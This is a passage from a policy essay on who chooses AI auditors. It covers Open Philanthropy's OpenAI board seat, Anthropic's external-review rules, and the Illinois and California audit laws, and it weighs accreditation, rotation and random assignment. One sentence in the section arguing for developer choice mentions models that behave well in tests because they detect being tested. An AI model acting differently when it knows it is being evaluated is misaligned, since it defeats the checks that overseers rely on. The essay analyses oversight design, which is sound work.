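Some readers were still unhappy, and one commented that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including the commenter and Christiano, to act with less integrity. Another thought it sensible for some thoughtful people to give up their public voice in return for influence inside powerful institutions, while others stay independent. Neither comment is evidence that Christiano will judge OpenAI too kindly. He thinks people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is good advice because it doesn't require anyone to trust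 him, but somebody outside the company needs enough access to verify the behavior and results.

### A grant that came with a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then solely a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI General Support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

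Here the funder, Open Philanthropy, had power over the developer, OpenAI, rather than the reverse. A director who attends OpenAI's meetings and whose organisation provides $10 million a year can press for more safety research in a way an outside critic cannot. But OpenAI had other large sources of money, so Open Philanthropy could not dictate terms.

Christiano and Dario Amodei, both researchers at OpenAI at the time, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Dario's sister, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties on the page announcing the grant, and OpenAI's staff reviewed that page before publication.

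Recusal could have dealt with some of these ties. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI one of the two organisations that best fitted its plans, largely because of its technical advisers' views. It discussed the grant with its advisers but did not say whether the two advisers who worked at OpenAI had stayed out of those discussions. They should have, and it would have been easy if other advisers knew the field well enough.

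Recusal would have been harder for Karnofsky, because his own staff would have been deciding whether to fund an organisation whose board he was about to join. Open Philanthropy could have removed the personal ties by giving the seat to somebody who didn't live with two of OpenAI's researchers, but that director would still have represented the funder. Open Philanthropy also planned to ask, when it considered renewing the grant, whether its involvement was helping OpenAI become a force for safety. Karnofsky's own work on the board would have been a large part of the answer, so somebody else needed to do that review.

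Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suspected that the real exchange was "mutual validation", in which OpenAI gained Open Philanthropy's backing as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. A defender in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* replied that start-ups commonly give seats to major backers and that Altman's attitude had been closer to a friendly invitation than a sale. Another comment there noted how hard it is to establish what any one director changed. It is therefore difficult to show either that the seat made OpenAI safer or that it made Open Philanthropy less critical.

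Karnofsky held the seat for a few years. One forum user recalled him saying that he had to give it up because Daniela Amodei was joining Anthropic, which she, Dario and five others founded in 2021. The reason remains uncertain because this account is second-hand and the three-year grant would have ended at about that time anyway.

If the recollection is right, Karnofsky had little choice but to resign. OpenAI's directors would have discussed research plans, hiring and fundraising, all of which would interest a competitor. Abstaining only from discussions of Anthropic would not have been enough, and abstaining from all these subjects would have kept him out of most of the board's work. Open Philanthropy, at least, had considered his engagement compatible with the seat while the Amodeis' interests lay with OpenAI, but the conflict became much more serious once they had a rival company.

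Outsiders can discuss these questions only because Open Philanthropy published the relationships. In August 2017, five months after the grant, it generally stopped publishing them and removed most of its earlier disclosures, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It was understandably concerned about the privacy of its staff and grantees, since few people want their engagements and housemates listed on a funder's website. Its decision-makers still consider such relationships before approving a grant. But Open Philanthropy could have kept publishing the ties of anyone about to join a grantee's board, which would have affected very few people.

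## Who chooses AI auditors under company commitments, laws and proposals

No law required Open Philanthropy to publish its relationships, so it could stop. Outside review of AI developers has also been mostly voluntary, so evaluators such as METR have had to negotiate terms with each company separately. Three arrangements made in 2026 still let the company under review choose its reviewer. Anthropic gave the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over who reviews its risk reports, Illinois passed a law requiring the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, and California decided to vet auditors without requiring anyone to hire them.

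### Anthropic's external reviewers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also aims to have outside organisations read a nearly complete private copy and publish their comments.

Anthropic commits to a full review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is probably doubling the pace of AI progress. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board and the Trust can each declare a report too heavily redacted. This protects well against a chief executive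 who would rather avoid a review, but only once Anthropic has decided that a model is highly capable.

The Trust can also request a review at any time, although the result may stay private. Version 3.2 of the policy, in April, gave the Trust this power and the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

The right to approve a reviewer is weaker than the right to choose one, because Anthropic proposes every candidate. But the trustees have no financial stake in the company and can replace most of its directors, which gives Anthropic a reason not to propose a weak candidate. The board could also abolish the approval right over the trustees' objections, because it only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy. The trustees would then have to decide whether to remove directors in response.

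Anthropic has unusually specific rules on conflicts of interest. The reviewing organisation, the people working on the review and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may have a relative, partner or housemate there. If a junior researcher at the evaluator owns shares in Anthropic, the evaluator can comply by keeping her off the review. If the evaluator's director owns shares, keeping her off the review is not enough, because everyone working on it ultimately reports to her. A similar rule at OpenAI in 2017 would have barred Open Philanthropy from reviewing it, because Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy and lived with two of OpenAI's researchers.

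The rule on financial dependence is much looser. Anthropic's example of whom to avoid is teams that "depend entirely" on it and similar companies for their income, reputation and success. Read literally, that would allow an evaluator that gets 90% of its income from AI developers and the rest from a foundation, while the accountants' threshold for a single listed client is 15%. Anthropic's test is better than the accountants' in one way, because it counts similar companies together. An evaluator that gets 10% of its income from each of ten AI developers would depend entirely on the industry without crossing the 15% threshold. The words "reputation and success" could also cover an evaluator that takes no fees but needs access to unreleased models.

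Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy who pays the reviewers, who can end a review early, or whether a fee counts as a financial interest. If a fee does count, Apollo Research could not charge Anthropic its usual price for a review.

The publication terms are good. Reviewers must not disclose confidential information, but Anthropic promises not to restrict anything else they publish, including complaints about how it behaved during the review. A general veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's review in May 2026 would probably conflict with that promise. Reviewers also comment on whether the redactions in the public report are reasonable.

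The timing is a bigger problem, because a review can arrive after the model is released. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve a Risk Report before the board and the Trust receive it. The reviewers may get it up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. If the board received a report on 1 March, the review might appear on 7 April, when a model released in mid-March would have been in use for about three weeks. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, which would let the trustees read the criticism while it could still affect their advice.

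About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The requirement for the Trust's approval and the detailed conflict rules apply to reviewers of Risk Reports. Anthropic sets no comparable rules for this compliance reviewer, though it could easily extend the existing ones.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stronger than its own commitments. It thinks third parties should probably decide which developers have to justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. It says it can't commit to these recommendations alone, because less careful competitors might overtake it. That is a serious argument against delaying a model for expensive security work, but a poor one against letting the trustees pick reviewers, since Anthropic would lose very little to its competitors by doing so.

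### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual independent audits from 2028. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. DLA Piper (July 2026) described it as the only US AI law that requires third-party audits. New York's RAISE Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, both from 2025, make developers describe how they use third parties but don't require an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

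The Illinois law leaves OpenAI free to choose its auditor. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but an endorsement from a company that the law will regulate doesn't prove that the law is weak.

Under the Act, the developer hires the auditor and may pay it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The audit provisions contain no list of approved auditors, no limit on how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer, and no restriction on replacing an auditor after an unfavourable report. An auditor in Illinois may have to worry about renewal every year, rather than once in every five reports as it would with a five-year contract.

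The Illinois General Assembly also left open who at the company makes the choice. The head of safety could pick the AI auditor, whereas a listed company's audit committee picks its financial auditor. The audit report must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for them have enough authority, so the head of safety might be choosing the assessor of her own department. Recusal could help here, because if she left the choice to directors who don't run the safety programme, the people being assessed would not have chosen the auditor. The directors would still represent the company, though, and might dislike a damaging report as much as she would.

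The ban on financial interests applies to the two organisations. For the individuals who do the audit, the Act requires the report to list their names, any conflicts of interest they have, and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts. As worded, the Act would allow an employee of the audit firm who owned $200,000 of the developer's shares to work on the audit if the report mentioned the shares. *Frontier AI Auditing* is stricter and would bar a lead auditor from holding such shares directly.

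Another clause might close the gap by requiring auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Under the accountants' rules, a member of the audit team could not keep shares in the client. But the Act doesn't name any standards, and AI auditing is a new field with few generally accepted ones. Illinois could avoid arguments over which standards apply by naming some before 2028.

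The ban also seems to miss shared investors. Sequoia invested in both OpenAI and Irregular, which has tested OpenAI's models. If Irregular applied to audit OpenAI, the ban would apply if either company had a financial interest in the other, but a shared investor doesn't obviously give them one.

The Act is strongest on access. It gives the auditor a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including complete versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. A developer that refused to hand over these materials would be breaking the law. METR had no such right when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

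Developers may impose security measures on the auditor, such as requiring it to read documents on the company's premises and restricting notes and copies. These measures make sense for details that would help someone steal a model, but much less sense for the minutes of a safety meeting. An auditor checking forty promises against several hundred pages of records will miss things if it can't take notes.

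The developer also controls publication. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must put a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. A false summary would probably be illegal, because the Act forbids materially misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its own safety framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

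But the Act gives the state officials a right only to the redacted report. If a developer labelled an embarrassing paragraph a trade secret, the officials could read the justification for the redaction but not the paragraph itself. The auditor would know what was missing, but the developer can require it to keep that confidential. Anthropic's voluntary policy is better on this point because it calls for an outsider to judge the redactions. Illinois could add a similar check by giving one official the right to read the complete report. The Act already exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests.

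### Auditing a company against its own promises

The Illinois audit covers compliance with the part of the Act that requires a developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must address ten subjects, such as how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and how it uses third parties, but the company decides most of what to promise on each.

Suppose one developer promises ten kinds of test before releasing a model and completes nine, while another promises two and completes both. The auditor will report a deviation by the first developer and may report none by the second. A careless reader might conclude that the second developer is safer. Auditor independence can't fix this, because even a fully independent auditor would have to report that the second developer kept its promises.

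A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against standards that the company didn't write. AI has few such standards yet, so checking companies against their own frameworks is a reasonable start. These checks are valuable when a company has made ambitious public promises and later finds them inconvenient. But they also give companies a reason to promise less, especially if the auditors are tough. If Illinois made auditors more independent without also setting minimum requirements for frameworks, audit reports might become more honest, but companies might also weaken their promises.

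### Vetted auditors in California

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a procedure for designating "independent verification organizations" that can assess the risks of AI systems. The law explicitly doesn't require any developer to hire one.

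The law written by Senator Jerry McNerney establishes a way to recognise competent evaluators, but developers decide whether any evaluations take place. His office calls it a voluntary framework. McNerney overstated its effect when he said that it was "establishing independent, third-party evaluations of artificial intelligence".

A designated verifier may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. When the agency writes its criteria, it must consider whether the verifier manages its conflicts of interest, keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement, and operates and is managed independently of the company. These are aims more than rules, so their effect depends on the criteria the agency writes. For example, the agency could adopt the accountants' 15% threshold or accept a verifier's assurance that it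 has a recusal policy.

The agency will be able to suspend or end a designation for several reasons, including conflicts of interest that impair independence. Verifiers must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on any funding changes that affect their independence. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the assessments, so a company that receives a bad one can apparently keep it private.

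AI companies will have some influence over the criteria, because the agency has to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know things that state officials don't. Competitors may object if one company tries to slant a standard in its own favour, but they all benefit from standards that are cheap to meet. Every discussion affects the engineers' employers, so recusal would exclude the engineers entirely. The agency therefore has to rely on its own staff to weigh their advice.

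An earlier draft of the bill, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers a much stronger reason to hire a verifier. The Attorney General would have designated certifiers for renewable three-year terms. If someone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing could show otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only one piece of evidence.

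Removing the presumption will probably reduce voluntary audits, but it seems right as long as developers choose their verifiers. Suppose the presumption would have saved a developer $50 million in expected legal costs, and a lenient certifier and a strict one both charged $3 million. The developer would have gained $47 million by hiring the lenient one and perhaps nothing by hiring the strict one, so it would have had a strong incentive to seek leniency. A legal benefit that large would be safer if someone other than the developer assigned the certifier.

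According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the second law requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, auditors must register before offering or conducting the audits the law covers. The public can report misconduct, and the agency may investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

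A registered auditor must turn down an audit if it has an interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. This standard resembles the American securities regulator's test of what a reasonable investor would conclude. It could cover ties that a list of banned relationships would miss, but it is vague, and auditors will have to apply it to themselves until the agency or a court gives examples.

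The bill's limits on auditors' employment became weaker as it progressed. According to its official summary, the final version forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company while they take part in its audit. Earlier versions would also have barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Without the waiting period, an auditor could start negotiating for a job with the company within days of signing a report. The general test might still disqualify somebody who had just left the company.

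Illinois requires audits but doesn't vet the auditors. California will vet auditors, but audits there are voluntary. A developer could hire a California-designated verifier for its Illinois audit, though neither law requires this. A discussion draft of a federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", would combine vetting with required audits. As DLA Piper describes it, the federal government would license and oversee verification organisations, and large developers would retain them for audits. The developers would still choose which licensed organisation to hire.

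| | Anthropic's policy | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must there be a review? | Only in limited cases or at the Trust's request | Every year from 2028 | No |
| Who selects? | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | The developer | Whoever wants an assessment |
| Who pays? | Not specified | The developer may | The assessed company may, at market rates |
| Who can dismiss? | Not specified | Not specified, but the developer hires each year | The state can end a designation or registration; nothing stops a client from hiring someone else |
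| Which ties are barred? | Financial interests, and close relationships with Anthropic staff | Financial interests between the two organisations | Interests reasonably expected to impair independence, and job talks during an audit |
| Can recusal cure a tie? | Yes for junior staff, no for their superiors or the organisation | Not required for staff, who need only disclose | Possibly, if the agency accepts it as a way to manage conflicts |
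| Who controls publication? | The reviewer, except for confidential information | The developer, within limits on redaction | No duty to publish assessments |

### The case for letting developers choose

One argument for letting developers choose their own assessors is that few people can do the work. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for the kind of review it wants, and calls its own arrangement an experiment. A reviewer of its Risk Reports has to understand, for example, how a model might behave well in a test because it has detected that it is being tested. A state official with no technical background might hire an accounting firm that has never tested a model.

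This is a good argument for excluding unqualified auditors, but it doesn't show that the developer should choose among the qualified ones. If eight organisations are competent to audit a developer, someone else can choose one of them without any loss of skill. The argument is much stronger if only one organisation is competent, but then the developer has almost no choice to make.

Security is a more serious concern. An auditor may learn how a developer protects its models, and each outside organisation with that knowledge is another target for thieves. A developer can investigate an auditor before sharing anything, and it may distrust one that also works for a rival. However, the security measures in the Illinois law would work just as well if someone else picked the auditor. California's law also lists cybersecurity lapses among the reasons for suspending a verifier. A developer should be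 able to object to a particular auditor on security grounds, provided someone else decides whether the objection is reasonable.

Having a public body appoint testers could also delay releases. When a company has a model ready, waiting six weeks for an appointment could be expensive and might tempt the company to test less. This is a strong argument against public appointment for pre-release tests, but it doesn't apply to an annual audit like the one in Illinois, whose date is known a year ahead. A public body could appoint the 2029 auditor in mid-2028 without delaying anything.

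The industry's case is reasonable for urgent tests of new models while the field is small, but weak for yearly audits of whether a company kept its promises.

### Accreditation

Accreditation means that a body checks an auditor's competence and independence before the auditor may work, and can later withdraw its approval. California's designation procedure and the licences in the federal draft are both forms of accreditation. Registration alone is less demanding, because an auditor mainly has to identify itself, pay a fee and follow the rules, although it can be removed from the list.

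The threat of losing accreditation can outweigh the threat of losing a client. In the invented example of a reviewer with a fault to report, an adverse report cost the reviewer $1.2 million in expected future work. Suppose that losing its accreditation would cost the same reviewer $40 million. If the regulator has a 10% chance of detecting a false report and then withdraws accreditation half the time, the expected loss from hiding the fault is

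0.1 × 0.5 × $40 million = $2 million

so honesty pays. If the regulator withdraws accreditation only once in every ten cases it detects, the expected loss falls to $400,000, and leniency pays again.

A regulator may well be reluctant to suspend an AI auditor when few others are qualified. If five developers need annual audits and only four organisations can do them, suspending one leaves the other three with all the work. The regulator might issue a warning instead, and auditors would learn that suspension is unlikely. Smaller penalties, such as barring one partner for a year, would be easier to impose.

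New auditors must also spend money and time on accreditation before they earn anything. If the criteria require years of experience with the most advanced models, they may exclude every organisation that developers haven't already given access, and the developers' past choices would then determine who qualifies. Government evaluators could help by giving new organisations supervised practice. Academic researchers could build a track record by evaluating models that anyone can download, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen.

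Accreditation doesn't stop a developer from shopping around for a lenient auditor. If two of eight accredited auditors are known to be lenient, a developer that can choose freely can hire one of them.

### Rotation and longer terms

Rotation requires a developer to change auditors after a fixed period. It helps most with familiarity, since a new auditor has no friendships to protect or earlier conclusions to defend. It does much less about auditors' hope of future business, as the failure of Gujarat's three-year limit showed.

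That problem could be worse among AI developers because there are only a handful of large clients. An auditor that upset one would worry about the others finding out. An auditor whose term was about to end might also soften its last report to appeal to the developer it hoped to audit next.

Frequent rotation also leaves auditors less time to audit. If a new auditor needs four months to understand a developer's systems, that learning would take up a third of a one-year term but about 7% of a five-year term.

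Appointing an auditor for a long term that the developer can't renew or cut short would be better than a short term that it can renew. With a five-year term, the auditor could publish four harsh annual reports in a row without losing the fifth year's work. Illinois does nearly the opposite by having developers retain an auditor annually, although a developer could sign a five-year contract under the same law. The main drawback of a long term is that the developer might be stuck with an incompetent auditor. The contract would need a way to end the appointment for bad work or a security breach, and a regulator would have to decide whether the developer's complaint was genuine, because a developer could otherwise call any unwelcome report bad work.

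### Pooled fees and public assignment

Under pooled fees, developers pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. California's AB 1405 also creates a fund, but that fund uses auditors' registration fees to run the registry, so the bill doesn't change who pays for an audit.

The cost would be small for companies of this size. Suppose the developers under the Illinois law had combined revenue of $200 billion and their audits cost $30 million a year in total. A levy of 0.015% of revenue would cover the audits. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $75,000, and one with $100 billion would pay $15 million. The smaller company would pay much less than its own audit cost, which would address the complaint that audits favour the largest companies.

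But half of the fund's money would come from the largest company. If contributions were voluntary, that company could threaten to leave, and the auditors would depend on it almost as much as if it had hired them directly. The levy therefore has to be compulsory. Contributors also shouldn't control the fund's board. Even if each developer's representative abstained from decisions about her own company's auditor, she would vote on her competitors' auditors and they would vote on hers. All of them would have a reason to keep the toughest auditor off the list.

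As in Gujarat, someone else also has to assign the auditors, and the simplest way is to draw them at random from an accredited list.

A random draw is less effective at preventing lenient audits if developers can reject auditors without giving a reason. Suppose two of the six auditors on a list are lenient. A random draw gives a developer a lenient auditor one time in three. If the developer may first reject any two names, it will reject two strict auditors, and its chance of getting a lenient one rises to one in two. If it may reject three, the chance is two in three. Developers should be allowed to challenge an auditor only for a stated reason, such as work for a direct competitor, and someone else should rule on the challenge.

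Random assignment can also produce a bad match. An auditor that specialises in biological weapons may know little about how companies protect their computer networks. Separate lists for each speciality would help, but if a list contains only one organisation, the developer knows years ahead which auditor it has to please. Random assignment needs more auditors than there are now, which is the best reason not to impose it everywhere at once. Guaranteed payment from a fund might be the quickest way to increase their number.

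A public body that assigns auditors may have its own interests. A government that buys a developer's models, or wants the developer to stay ahead of foreign rivals, might prefer a lenient audit. It might also want a harsh audit of a company that has criticised it. Drawing auditors at random reduces this danger because officials have less to decide, but they still control which auditors are on the list. Publishing the admission criteria and the reasons for every rejection would let outsiders check for favouritism.

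Developers would lose some control under these arrangements and auditors some freedom to choose their clients, which seems acceptable for an annual audit that a law requires. But if the draw were compulsory for voluntary tests of an unreleased model, a developer that disliked the auditor it drew could cancel the test. A better rule for now would let the developer pick any accredited tester, provided it announced the choice in advance and could not stop the tester from publishing.

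Illinois will be the first state able to see how its system affects auditors. Its emergency management agency must report on AI safety and recommend any changes to the law by 1 January 2029, and every year after that. The agency will also receive a redacted copy of every audit report. Once developers have hired auditors for a second year, it can compare the auditors who kept their clients with those who lost them. If auditors who reported serious problems lose clients much more often than the rest, the agency will have a strong reason to recommend that someone other than the developers choose the auditors.
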